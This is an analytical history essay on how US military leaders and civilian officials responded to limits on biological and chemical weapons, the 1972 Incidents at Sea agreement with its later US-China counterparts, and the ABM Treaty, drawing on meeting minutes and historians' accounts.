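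General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, came close to the opposite position. On May 29, 1945, three weeks after Germany surrendered, he discussed with Secretary of War Henry Stimson the possibility of using gas against Japanese troops holding out in fortified positions. He argued that gas was no less humane than phosphorus and flamethrowers, and he expected that public opinion would have to be managed. Japan had little power to retaliate by then, so the timing of Marshall's interest fits what deterrence predicts. His remark about the public fits Price's argument about the taboo, because generals do not usually have to plan how to explain a new kind of shell. Fear of retaliation was probably the main restraint on officers, and the taboo made first use more difficult politically.

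### Nixon's review of 1969

The Nixon administration took up the question of biological weapons in 1969, when protest over the Vietnam War was making unusual weapons a political problem. The Army was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near its testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas trial. On April 30, 1969, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, a former Republican congressman, asked the White House for a review. In *The September 11th Sourcebooks*, a guide to the declassified papers, Wampler (2001) attributes the request to the criticism that Laird expected. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered the study on May 28 in *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (1969) and set a deadline of September 5.

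The Defense Department's contribution was late, and Kissinger extended the deadline by a month. The department was also divided. Laird's office wanted to keep only defensive research, such as vaccines and warning devices, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS) wanted to keep the weapons. An unsigned National Security Council staff summary listed four options: a full capability that included lethal agents, a capability limited to agents that only make people ill, research for both attack and defense, and defensive research alone. No agency "except possibly JCS" backed any of the first three.

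The summary gave military reasons as well as political ones. Doctors might take days to recognize an attack, and a counterattack would then take time to arrive and to infect anyone. Nuclear weapons could already do whatever a lethal germ weapon might do to an enemy's population. Germs that merely disabled people seemed useful only against a poor country that could neither defend itself nor retaliate.

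#### The admiral's case in October

On October 30 a committee of senior officials met at the White House to prepare the issue for the president, with Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy speaking for the chiefs. According to the National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), Kissinger asked whether the chiefs favored a full capability, and Vannoy said yes. Ronald Spiers of the State Department said his department would recommend opposing the chiefs.

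Vannoy made three arguments for the weapons. The United States needed offensive weapons to test its defenses, so a purely defensive program made no sense. Disabling germs would help capture an island, because one agent caused a high fever that began within two to four days and lasted a week or more. And if a strict nuclear agreement came into force, the country might face a Soviet germ arsenal that it could not match. The last argument is unusual because it uses one arms limit as a reason to refuse another.

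The other officials were not persuaded. When Kissinger asked whether the disabling agent might kill people who were already weak, Vannoy acknowledged some deaths, possibly among children, the elderly and the sick. Vincent McRae of the White House science office said that there was little data with which to judge the agents even on an island, and that the military would probably choose germ weapons only in rare circumstances. Vannoy also conceded that the United States had no militarily significant quantity of lethal agents. But the CIA's representative agreed with him that, without inspectors on the spot, the United States could not tell whether another country was making such weapons.

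#### Wheeler before the president

Nineteen days later General Wheeler took the case to Nixon and the full National Security Council. In the minutes, which Mauroni reprints, Wheeler argued that the main value of the biological program was deterrence and that it was cheap at $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. The plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production in 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two to three years. If an enemy used germs and the United States had none, the president would have to answer with a massive conventional attack or with nuclear weapons. The chiefs believed that having no response would be a catastrophe, so they wanted to keep the present stockpile and the option to make more.

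Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, answered that an attack might take two weeks to show itself and a reply another two weeks to work. Wheeler soon spoke again, saying, "We don't feel as strongly about BW [biological warfare] as about CW [chemical warfare]." He now asked for a minimal research program aimed at defense. That was close to the position of Laird, who had not yet spoken.

When Laird did speak, he said that biological weapons had no deterrent quality and that the United States should renounce them. He was equally firm that chemical weapons were necessary. He objected to any paper that treated the two together because he thought opponents of biological weapons would then oppose chemical weapons too. Secretary of State William Rogers remarked that there was not really much disagreement. Nixon announced the decision on November 25.

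The chiefs' response to the biological renunciation counts as acceptance under pressure on the scale. They advised against it on paper, through Vannoy and in Wheeler's opening statement, then gave way in the president's presence. This is a comparatively mild example, because the minutes show no order or threat, only that nobody else at the meeting took the chiefs' side.

Officers did not favor arms control more than civilian hawks in this case. Laird was hawkish on Soviet missiles and wanted to protect the chemical arsenal, but he was more willing than the chiefs to give up germ weapons. Nixon told the meeting that the congressional committees overseeing the armed forces would have to be briefed and would "be against it." Their members would have been the hawks to compare with the chiefs if they had fought the decision, but the renunciation needed no treaty and so no vote.

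#### Did any officer object?

According to a common account of the decision, Laird met with the chiefs twice a week during 1969 and found that none of them opposed ending the biological program. The officers reportedly considered the weapons useless compared with nuclear ones and asked only to continue defensive research and keep the chemical arsenal.

The minutes contradict the first part of the account. The chiefs' representative asked for a full capability in October, and their chairman asked for the stockpile in November. Time's *Defense*, a news report on the announcement, also said that Nixon had "rebuffed the generals' argument," although the argument it described covered both kinds of weapon. The second part is much more accurate, since by the end of the November meeting Wheeler was defending only defensive research and the chemical arsenal.

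Both accounts could be partly true if the individual chiefs cared less about the program than their joint position implied. The Army ran the program, and Halperin's story about the 1968 refusal explains how the Army staff's opinion could become the opinion of all the chiefs. An officer who privately thought the weapons useless would have had no reason to say so in a joint paper about another service's program, but he might well have told Laird in person. Laird also had reason, in 1969 and later, to describe his decision as one the military shared.

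The concession Halperin remembered the chairman making to Nixon is not in the November minutes. Wheeler's second statement means the same thing, so Halperin may have been remembering its sense or another conversation.

#### Why the program had few defenders

The Army's biological program had almost none of the features that lead a service to defend a program. It was small, with stockpiles that Wheeler measured in pounds rather than tons, and 80 percent of its spending went to research, development and testing. It was not part of the career path of bomber pilots, submariners or armored officers. Outside the Army, the clearest use anyone offered was in island landings, the Navy's kind of operation, and even that depended on an agent whose effects McRae considered ambiguous.

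Support from the other services was therefore a courtesy. The chiefs gave up nothing by signing a joint position, but defending it against the president would have lost them some of his goodwill, which they needed for the war in Vietnam and for missiles. Kissinger noticed the same lack of interest in October, when he called the program's low priority a form of "tacit arms control."

Retired officers could think quite differently. Wampler cites a retired general, formerly head of the biological program, who declared in 1964 that spreading brucellosis, a disease that causes fever, over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe. Someone who had spent years working on the weapon could believe in it much more than the officers who would have had to use it.

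#### Holding on to gas

The chiefs were more stubborn about chemical weapons, and they did not do as well as they had hoped there either. All agencies agreed that the United States should not be the first to use lethal gas. Kissinger saw no harm in the promise, since "we could always change our mind." The chiefs accepted it on the condition that they keep enough gas to retaliate. That condition preserved most of what the limit might have taken away because, as Vannoy pointed out, a force able to retaliate could also strike first.

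The chiefs disagreed with Laird about how large a chemical stockpile the United States needed. The country had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, of which 13,000 were mustard gas, an old agent that blisters skin and lungs. Laird wanted to destroy the mustard gas and make nothing new until engineers finished developing binary weapons, which keep two safer chemicals apart until firing. The chiefs replied that this would leave no real ability to retaliate.

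Asked what an adequate chemical capability would be, Vannoy said eight tons per division per day, enough to destroy the forces of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact in combination with conventional weapons. Kissinger found it inconceivable that the United States would rely on gas if its enemies attacked Western Europe. Only the chiefs had favored a full-scale chemical reply. According to Kissinger's briefing notes, published by the State Department as *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, such a reply would cost $2 billion to $3 billion or more and require at least three times the stocks then held abroad.

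Nixon's decision gave neither side everything it wanted. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) separated the chemical and biological programs by name, as Laird wished. It kept a chemical arsenal for deterrence and retaliation and left stocks in Germany in place. It extended the promise of no first use to disabling chemicals, which Vannoy had wanted for seizing ground without destroying it. The promise did not cover tear gas or herbicides, which Wheeler had defended as ways to save American lives in Vietnam.

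Mauroni, a former Army chemical officer, regrets that Congress and others went on treating the two kinds of weapon as one, which he says hurt the modernization of chemical weapons. If he is right, the chiefs had a reason to defend a germ program they did not much want, because it protected the chemical program they did want. That motive would explain Wheeler's opening statement, but it fits his retreat only loosely. When Wheeler retreated, DuBridge had already said that turning to gas would be better than turning to nuclear weapons, but Laird, the firmest civilian defender of the chemical arsenal, had not yet spoken.

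#### Motive in minutes and memoranda

The record of November 18 is good evidence of who held which position and the order in which positions changed, but poor evidence of why. The meeting lasted an hour and 43 minutes, and the record fills only a few pages of short remarks, so someone chose what to keep. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an official guide to the documents, notes that the minutes do not indicate who drafted them. A passing remark by Wheeler may be missing, and an apparent concession may have come with qualifications.

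The speakers were also partly relying on prepared arguments. In October Kissinger asked whether Wheeler would tell the president about the danger of a Soviet germ arsenal after a nuclear agreement, and Vannoy answered that the chiefs' staff would recommend it. The argument does not appear in the minutes of the November meeting, perhaps because Wheeler found it weak or because the note-taker left it out. Staff papers show what an organization thought it should argue, which is not necessarily what its chief believed.

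Wheeler's retreat is consistent with at least three motives from the theories above. He may have thought germ weapons useless, given them up to keep gas, or seen which way Nixon was leaning. A private diary, or the separate papers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, could help distinguish these motives. The civilian records also leave motives unclear. In a telephone call on November 17, Laird told Kissinger that biological warfare "cannot be supported by anyone," a political judgment. The next day he told the president that it had no deterrent quality, a strategic judgment, and he may have been sincere both times.

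### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The chiefs kept their chemical arsenal for another two decades. Mauroni recounts that President Reagan persuaded Congress to restart production, and that his successor, George H. W. Bush, ended the offensive program in anticipation of a global treaty. That treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in January 1993. It goes much further than the Geneva Protocol, because its members may not make, store or use chemical weapons, must destroy those they have, and must admit international inspectors to military sites and chemical plants.

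The Warsaw Pact army that Vannoy had wanted to destroy when he asked for eight tons per division per day no longer existed. In 1985 Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the existing stockpile, which was leaking and aging. In the 1991 Gulf War, American commanders had faced an Iraqi army with a large gas arsenal and had planned to win without using gas themselves. American troops were now the most likely victims of chemical weapons in a future war.

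General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Senate that the Chemical Weapons Convention was clearly in the national interest from a military point of view, and the other chiefs endorsed it too. They argued that the United States was getting rid of its chemical weapons anyway, so the treaty mainly bound other countries, and that American forces would be less likely to face these weapons if fewer countries had them. They thought the country could deter chemical attacks with its other weapons and good protective equipment.

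Four former defense secretaries opposed the treaty. James Schlesinger, Caspar Weinberger and Donald Rumsfeld testified against it before the Foreign Relations Committee in April 1997, and Dick Cheney, who had been in office when the negotiations ended, sent a letter. Their main arguments were these:

- The countries most likely to use gas, such as Iraq, Libya and North Korea, would stay outside the treaty or cheat.
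- Inspectors could not reliably find small-scale production. James Woolsey, then director of central intelligence, had told the Senate in 1994 that he lacked high confidence in detecting it.
- Articles on helping members to defend themselves and on trade in chemicals could spread useful technology to hostile members such as Iran.
- A ban that did not work would lull the country into neglecting its own protection.

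The critics had a good point about verification, and the treaty's supporters largely conceded it. Schlesinger and his colleagues thought an unverifiable ban was worse than none. The chiefs instead compared the treaty with a world in which the United States destroyed its gas and nobody else had promised to. Their comparison was more realistic, since Congress had already decided on destruction. The worry about complacency depended on future budgets, and the Senate tried to address it with a condition on keeping up chemical defenses.

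The Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention on April 24, 1997, by 74 votes to 26, seven more than needed, and attached 28 conditions. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted in favor. On the scale, the Joint Chiefs count as supporting the convention, because the conditions came from senators and the chiefs had not made their endorsement depend on them.

The 1997 debate over ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention is the clearest case in the chemical and biological record of military leaders supporting a treaty that civilian hawks opposed. Both sides took public positions on the same text in the same weeks, and the hawks were former defense secretaries who knew the subject well. Loyalty to President Clinton might explain the chiefs' support, but the explanation is weak. A Republican administration had negotiated the treaty, and Colin Powell and Norman Schwarzkopf,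 who had retired from the military and no longer answered to a president, also endorsed it.

The 1997 Senate vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention does not clearly show why officers accept limits. Civilians were divided, and William Perry, defense secretary until that January, supported the treaty. The Joint Chiefs gave up only what Congress had already taken away. No service's identity or large budget depended on gas, and the danger of meeting it in battle was real, so it is unclear which of these reasons led the chiefs to support the treaty. Schlesinger and the other critics did not want the old stockpile back either, but they disagreed with the chiefs about whether a promise from other governments was worth having. That same year, the chiefs refused to give up landmines, which they still planned to use.

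## Case record: the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement restricted how American and Soviet warships and aircraft behaved near each other, which is the kind of limit that officers who fear accidents should favor. Unlike the gas and germ treaties, which covered weapons that most services could do without, it took away no weapons.

### Collisions and mock attacks

In the first two decades after the Second World War, most dangerous encounters between the US and Soviet navies happened near the Soviet coast. In the mid-1960s the Soviet Navy began to challenge the US Navy on every ocean. According to a paper by the naval historian David Winkler in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), Soviet ships aimed their weapons at American carrier groups, fired flares, shone blinding searchlights and maneuvered dangerously while the Americans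 were launching aircraft or taking on supplies. A carrier has to hold a steady course while its aircraft take off and land, and two ships joined by a fuel hose cannot turn sharply, so a captain forced to dodge at such a moment put his crew at risk.

The Americans also took part in the harassment at sea. Elmo Zumwalt, who headed the US Navy from 1970 to 1974, called the encounters "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken." He had played it himself in 1962, when he commanded the USS *Dewey* in an encounter with a Soviet frigate in the Baltic. Official statements always blamed the Russians, he wrote, but "it took two to play the game." His Soviet counterpart, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, complained that American warplanes shadowed Soviet cargo ships to intimidate them.

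In May 1967, a Soviet destroyer collided with the USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan, and another hit the same ship the next day. The collisions drew the American public's attention. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, proposed that the government consider letting the Navy fire when Soviet ships challenged it like this. President Johnson's administration offered talks instead.

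### From proposal to signature

According to a review of Winkler's later book published by Air University, the State Department approached the Soviet foreign ministry in 1968 to propose talks on "safety of the sea." Winkler dates the proposal to April 16, while the Federation of American Scientists puts it in March. A Soviet plane crashed near the carrier USS *Essex* in May, but Moscow did not take up the offer for more than two years.

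On November 10, 1970, Georgi Korniyenko, a Soviet foreign ministry official, told Boris Klosson, the American chargé d'affaires in Moscow, that his government was ready to talk. Klosson guessed at two causes. The evening before, a Soviet destroyer had collided with the British carrier *Ark Royal* in the Mediterranean, killing Soviet sailors. The Soviet Union had also been holding an American general, Edward Scherrer, whose plane had strayed into Soviet Armenia in October, and it may have wanted to repair relations. Winkler rejects the first explanation because no bureaucracy reacts overnight, and he thinks the Scherrer affair explains only the timing.

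In February 1971 the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* ordered a group that included the Joint Chiefs of Staff to study the "military and intelligence factors." John Warner, the under secretary of the Navy, led the American delegation to Moscow that October. The Soviet Navy ran the visit itself and promised the Americans that they would not meet the usual obstacles. That same week, the two governments announced that Nixon would visit Moscow the following May. Herbert Okun, Warner's deputy, saw at once that leaders like to have something to sign at a summit and said, "Baby, we have a deal here."

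The first round produced a provisional understanding that met all the major American objectives. The Soviets also wanted to discuss encounters between aircraft, which Warner's instructions did not allow, and he expected them to withhold final approval until a second round. Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council staff cautiously supported continuing. In *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks* (Sonnenfeldt 1971), he called a formal understanding "probably in our interests" but wanted a study first, to protect American operations and intelligence gathering. A week later, Kissinger ordered one in *National Security Study Memorandum 140* (Kissinger 1971). He put a representative of the defense secretary in charge and asked whether the result should be an understanding between the two navies or between the two governments.

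The second round took place in Washington in May 1972. Warner, by then secretary of the Navy, and Gorshkov signed the agreement for their governments in Moscow on May 25. The treaty limiting missile defenses, signed at the same summit, drew far more attention.

### The rules

Most of the rules answer a specific practice of the 1960s.

| What crews had been doing | What the agreement requires |
|---|---|
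| Aiming weapons and rehearsing attacks | No simulated attacks on the other side's ships or aircraft |
| Firing flares at ships | No launching of objects toward them |
| Shining searchlights into the bridge | No illuminating of the other side's bridges |
| Disrupting a carrier group | No interference with the other side's formations |
| Trailing a ship closely to gather intelligence | A safe distance that does not hamper or endanger the ship |
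| Flying low over ships | The greatest caution in approaching, with no aerobatics overhead and no dropping of hazardous objects nearby |

The agreement also requires captains to take steps to avoid collisions, refrain from maneuvering in heavy traffic, use recognized signals when ships maneuver near each other, and tell nearby vessels when submarines are exercising. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to nonmilitary ships.

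The agreement gives no figure for a safe distance. A captain who came within 900 yards would have broken a fixed limit of, say, 1,000 yards whatever the circumstances, but under the signed text he could argue that 900 yards was safe in that sea at that speed. The Soviets wanted fixed distances and kept asking for them at later meetings. The US Navy refused because American intelligence collectors needed to get close to Soviet ships, which were much harder to see in port than American ones, which opened to visitors on hundreds of foreign calls. The Americans also feared setting a precedent for the negotiations then under way on the law of the sea.

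The Navy's refusal to accept fixed distances is the best evidence of what it valued. Fixed distances would probably have prevented some collisions, so fear of accidents alone would have led officers to accept them. They wanted safer encounters only as long as they could keep collecting intelligence and sailing where they liked. Moscow later proposed banning naval exercises in busy sea lanes and straits, which would have restricted the Navy much more, and the US government rejected that too.

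### Signals, attachés and the yearly review

The two navies added a set of special signals in the agreement's first year, so that captains without a common language could tell each other what they were about to do. A captain who thought the other side had broken the rules reported it up his chain of command. If his superiors thought the matter was serious enough, they contacted the other navy through its attaché, the officer who represents it at an embassy.

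Each year, usually in late spring, delegations led by admirals met to review the incidents, alternating between Washington and Moscow. They kept the discussions out of the news, which made it easier for an admiral to admit a violation. Winkler, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2023, recalls that the American naval staff had a stamp reading "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY" for the papers. Peter Schoette, a diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had violated the agreement and promise to punish him. Schoette thought this unheard of in arms control talks.

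The delegations also came to know each other. Soviet hosts once lost the luggage of Vice Admiral John Weinel, the American who led the early reviews. Winkler (2016), in *trust began with a lie*, recounts that when Weinel returned to Moscow a year later, the Soviet officers at the airport timed the unloading and Admiral Alekseyev proudly announced the result. Serving in these delegations did not harm an officer's career. Vice Admiral William Crowe, pictured with his Soviet counterpart after the 1979 review in the Naval Historical Center's *Online Library of Selected Images*, later became chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

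#### The *Harlan County* complaint

In the spring of 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy sent the landing ship USS *Harlan County* to watch a Soviet antisubmarine exercise in the Barents Sea. According to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, the Americans counted six Soviet violations by ships and aircraft between April 11 and 18. Navy officials in Washington protested to the Soviet naval attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Two more incidents followed, on April 20 and 26.

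The next yearly review was due in Moscow on May 12. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing it, and on April 29 one of his vice admirals asked the defense secretary's office to approve a 90-day delay if Hayward wanted one. Civilians in that office had already thought of postponing the meeting or moving it to Vienna because of Afghanistan. Their legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against a delay because the Soviets could say that the United States had broken the agreement and demand to renegotiate it, and because the review existed so that a navy could seek redress for violations. The office did not approve the delay, and two weeks later the delegation was in Moscow discussing the *Harlan County*.

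The Americans showed their displeasure by declining the lavish excursions outside the capital. The Soviet officers resented this and repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

In this dispute, a civilian lawyer protected the agreement, while the Navy's senior officers were ready to suspend part of it. But the officers wanted only to delay one meeting, and nobody proposed dropping the rules.

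### Did incidents become rarer?

John Lehman, Reagan's secretary of the Navy and an advocate of a much larger fleet, told reporters in 1983 that the agreement had "worked very well." In 1985 he said the number of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early ..." Praise for an agreement with Moscow is more persuasive from a hawk like Lehman than from a diplomat who helped negotiate it. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones reached a similar judgment in his 1985 article *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*.

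Counts of incidents are scarcer than judgments about the agreement. According to *Incidents at Sea*, Bogart's review of Winkler's 2017 book, Winkler lists about 250 hostile encounters between American forces and those of the Soviet Union or its clients from 1945 to 1972, and more than 300 reportable incidents from 1972 to 2016. That is about nine a year before the agreement and seven a year after it.

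This small drop proves little. The later figure includes incidents with China, which makes the improvement with Russia look smaller than it was. The two lists may also use different thresholds, since a navy preparing for a yearly meeting has a reason to record minor episodes it would once have ignored. A yearly average over 27 years also hides how concentrated the incidents were in the late 1960s. Other things besides the rules changed after 1972. The Vietnam War ended, relations between the governments improved for some years, and after 1991 the Russian fleet was much smaller and spent less time at sea.

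Better evidence comes from cases in which behavior changed after a complaint. Lehman said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped." The Soviets objected to the way American fighters closed in on their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships interfered with the American salvage operation but stopped once the Americans warned them about their obligations. Ronald Kurth, a retired rear admiral who attended many reviews, recalled that the Soviet delegation did everything possible at the next meeting to restore confidence.

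The rules did not end dangerous flying. Two Russian attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic in April 2016, and in February 2017 a Russian attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the USS *Porter* at more than 500 knots. Richard Moss, a historian at the US Naval War College, cites both cases in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. He thinks the time may have come for fixed minimum distances, at least for aircraft, because radar and satellite positioning make distances easy to measure and ships no longer need to be close to watch each other.

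### Why both navies wanted rules

The plainest motive for both navies was the safety of their own ships. Rear Admiral Robert Hilton, who took part in the reviews, wrote that neither country wanted imprudent officers to damage valuable ships or cause a confrontation between governments. An American captain could not prevent a reckless Soviet maneuver, but the Soviet Navy could, so each navy needed the other's help to protect its own crews.

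Under the agreement, neither side gave up any ships or its freedom to sail on and fly over the high seas. Because the agreement needed no Senate vote, the president also did not have to offer the Joint Chiefs new programs in return for their endorsement.

The Soviet Navy had further reasons to want an agreement. During the first round of talks, a Soviet captain told an American delegate, Robert Congdon, that the fleet had grown so fast that men in their early thirties commanded its new missile ships. He said his superiors doubted these men's maturity and ship handling and had invited the Americans partly "to implement some controls." The Soviet merchant fleet had grown to more than 13 million tons of cargo capacity, the sixth largest in the world, and Western navies could easily attack it. Winkler also suspects that the navy was pursuing its own interests as a service, since it ranked low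 among the Soviet armed forces and no other branch had a direct relationship with its American counterpart.

Winkler's list relies on American observers and on Soviet behavior because he did not have the Soviet Navy's internal papers, and Congdon was recalling his conversation two decades later. Still, the captain's remark fits the motive of keeping control over one's own forces unusually well, and an officer would be unlikely to invent a story that made his navy look unprepared.

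#### Who in Washington was for it

The State Department proposed the talks, and Warner, a civilian, pressed for a second round. Defense Secretary Laird forwarded Warner's report with a memorandum of agreement. Sonnenfeldt had doubts about the risks, and naval intelligence opposed one possible provision. The Joint Chiefs were represented on both study groups, but the White House papers of 1971 do not show the chiefs' opinion, because they are orders for studies, written before the chiefs had answered.

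The uniformed Navy counts as having supported the agreement on the scale. It did not propose the idea, and it asked for no safeguards in return for its support. It did insist on keeping distances out of the text, but this changed the limit itself and was not a demand for something in return.

The case is weak evidence that officers favor limits more than civilian hawks do, because no prominent hawk is on record as opposing the agreement. Ford's idea of letting ships fire was a reaction to the collisions and came a year before the proposal for talks. The hawks of the Reagan years kept the agreement going. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, barred his delegation from traveling overnight outside Moscow in 1982. He postponed the 1985 review from May to November after a Soviet soldier killed an American major, Arthur Nicholson, in East Germany, but the meetings then resumed.

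### The skeptical reading

Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, argues that the American and Soviet governments each cared more about reducing incidents in the way that best suited their other aims than about joining forces against a common danger. In his view the agreement did not relieve tension and "merely changed the form of confrontation." His argument appears in *Beyond Competition*, the Wilson Center's announcement of a lecture based on American records.

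The first half of this argument is convincing. The dispute over fixed distances was about who could spy on whom, and the Soviet Navy gained standing by having the Americans treat it as an equal. The second half relies on a standard that the agreement's negotiators had not set, since they expected the two navies to keep trailing each other. Preventing collisions does not end the rivalry, but it means that fewer sailors die and a president has fewer occasions to decide whether to shoot.

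Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Norway, Japan and several other countries copied the agreement in their own deals with Moscow, and in 1994 a group of Arab states and Israel agreed on a similar text for the Middle East. People who want rules for military AI also cite the 1972 agreement as a model.

### China and the consultative agreement

American officers and officials were much less willing to sign the same thing with China. When the two defense ministries negotiated an agreement in the 1990s, the US delegation kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title because of their Cold War associations. Raul Pedrozo, a retired Navy captain and former Navy lawyer, later set out a broader case in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, an article subtitled "A Recipe for Disaster." He argued that:

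- Such an agreement would raise the Chinese navy, which he did not consider a global force, to the rank of the Soviet one, and might win it a larger share of China's defense budget.
- Moscow and Washington had both wanted free access to the oceans, whereas China claims a right to restrict foreign military activity in waters up to 200 miles from its coast.
- Coast guard vessels, fishing boats and small cargo ships carry out most of the harassment, and an agreement between navies would not bind them.
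- China had broken earlier promises to its neighbors.
- International collision rules, which the Soviet agreement predated, already cover the danger.

The points about the 200-mile zone and the fishing boats are the strongest, because both describe problems that better wording could not fix. The argument about prestige is weaker now that China's navy has become the largest in the world by number of ships without an American agreement. Pedrozo's objection shows that an officer can reject a rule of behavior for reasons that have nothing to do with safety, and in this case the resistance came from the military's own lawyers.

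The United States and China adopted most elements of the 1972 agreement anyway, through separate agreements. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 set up yearly closed meetings with alternating hosts, but no signals. Western Pacific navies later developed a shared signal code, the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, and 21 of them confirmed in 2014 that they would use it. In November 2014 the American and Chinese defense ministers signed rules of behavior for ships, which included language from the 1972 text against aiming guns and fire-control radars. The two countries added rules for aircraft in 2015.

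The rules agreed with China have held up less well than the Soviet ones. Winkler gives several reasons. Leaders now learn of incidents from videos on social media, so Chinese admirals are unlikely to admit to bad flying. China signed through its defense ministry, and its leaders have repeatedly ordered the ministry to cut off military contacts, usually over Taiwan. Admiral Samuel Paparo, before he took command of American forces in the Pacific, said he believed that Chinese crews had orders "to be more aggressive." If he is right, rules against accidents address the wrong problem, because pilots who come too close are following orders. Winkler proposes an agreement between the two governments, which would bind more than the defense ministry.

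### The agreements in 2025 and 2026

The consultations with China are active. The two militaries held their annual session in Hawaii in November 2025 and discussed typical encounters at sea and in the air (China Daily, 2025). They met again in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, 2026, and reviewed how both sides had followed the 2014 rules, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). In September 2026, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington, the two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible," according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). By mid-November the talks on it were moving slowly. *The United States and China Prepare a Memorandum to Prevent Military Incidents* (Tserkovny, 2026), a Russian news item citing the South China Morning Post, attributes this to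 disagreement inside the American administration. The item does not name the sides, so it is unclear whether the disagreement supports the claim about officers and hawks.

The agreement with Russia survives, but with less activity. Congress restricted military cooperation with Russia after the seizure of Crimea in 2014, but delegations met in Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017. In May 2021, nine months before the full invasion of Ukraine, the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) reported what appears to be the last publicly announced review. In February 2026 the two countries agreed to reopen a separate high-level military channel, closed since the fall of 2021. It links General Alexus Grynkewich, the American commander in Europe, with Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff, according to gCaptain (2026).

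Russia still proposes agreements like the 1972 one to other countries. In October 2026 its embassy in Copenhagen announced that Denmark had refused to discuss one, according to *Denmark Rejected Russia's Proposal on Preventing Incidents at Sea* (Kartashov, 2026), a report in a Russian government newspaper. The embassy complained that a Danish military helicopter had come within 10 meters of a Russian warship in June. In September a Russian corvette fired two red signal flares toward another Danish helicopter, much as Soviet crews had fired flares at American ships in the 1960s.

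## Case record: missile defense and the ABM Treaty, 1967 to 2002

On May 26, 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It banned nationwide defenses, which left the US Army with a fraction of the program it had planned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted more defenses than the treaty allowed, but by the late 1980s they were defending it against civilians who wanted to be free of its limits.

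### How missile defenses work and why they can feed a race

An ABM system uses radars to find incoming warheads, computers to predict their paths, and interceptor missiles to destroy them. The interceptors of the 1960s carried nuclear warheads, so they did not have to hit their targets directly. An area defense covers a large region, including its cities, while a point defense covers a small target, such as a field of missile silos.

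Suppose a country has 100 missiles with one warhead each, and its rival builds 100 interceptors that never miss. The country can no longer threaten its rival. If it fits three warheads to each missile, 200 of its 300 warheads get through. The rival now needs 200 more interceptors to be safe again, while the country has built no new missiles. McNamara used this argument against the chiefs, telling them that either side could overwhelm a defense with extra warheads and decoys for much less than the defense would cost.

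Defenses can also make striking first more tempting. A side that destroys 90 of its rival's 100 missiles on the ground has to stop only the last 10, so a defense too thin to stop a full attack might still stop the retaliation. A government that fears this has reason to build more missiles or to launch them early. In May 1969, American officials preparing for arms talks used war games to test how various limits would affect both sides through 1978. They found that Soviet forces could retaliate strongly in every case except those where area defenses exceeded 500 interceptors.

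### From a national shield to two sites

In the 1960s the Joint Chiefs wanted a "heavy" system that would protect the country against a Soviet attack. In 1967 McNamara approved only a "light" one, called Sentinel, against the few missiles that China might have by the mid-1970s. In March 1969 Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, a plan for 12 sites that would mainly protect missile fields, bomber bases and command posts. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1969–1972* (Poole 2013), an official history that draws on the chairman's diary, reports that Nixon and Kissinger wanted a defense program partly as something to trade in the SALT negotiations. On August 6, 1969, the Senate rejected two amendments to halt Safeguard, one by a vote of 51 to 49 and the other on a 50 to 50 tie.

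Each service chief judged the program by what it would do for his own forces. The Army ran it, and its chief, General William Westmoreland, wanted to extend it to cities. In 1971 he asked for 16 sites when the joint plan had 12. General John McConnell of the Air Force would not say that his bombers needed protection. His successor, General John Ryan, wanted an additional kind of defense for Air Force missile silos only. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who thought more of the strategic budget should go to submarines, said his instinct was to ask for two sites rather than four.

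The joint position shrank as the talks went on.

| Date | What the chiefs asked for | What the president decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | A heavy shield against a Soviet attack | A light defense against China |
| April 1970 | 12 sites on each side | An offer to defend only the two capitals |
| June 1971 | Four sites and 400 interceptors on each side | An offer of one site with 100 interceptors, or three with 300 |
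| November 1971 | Three sites, one of them at the capital | No change to an offer of one site or two |
| May 1972 | Three sites, though they would live with two | Two sites with 100 interceptors each |

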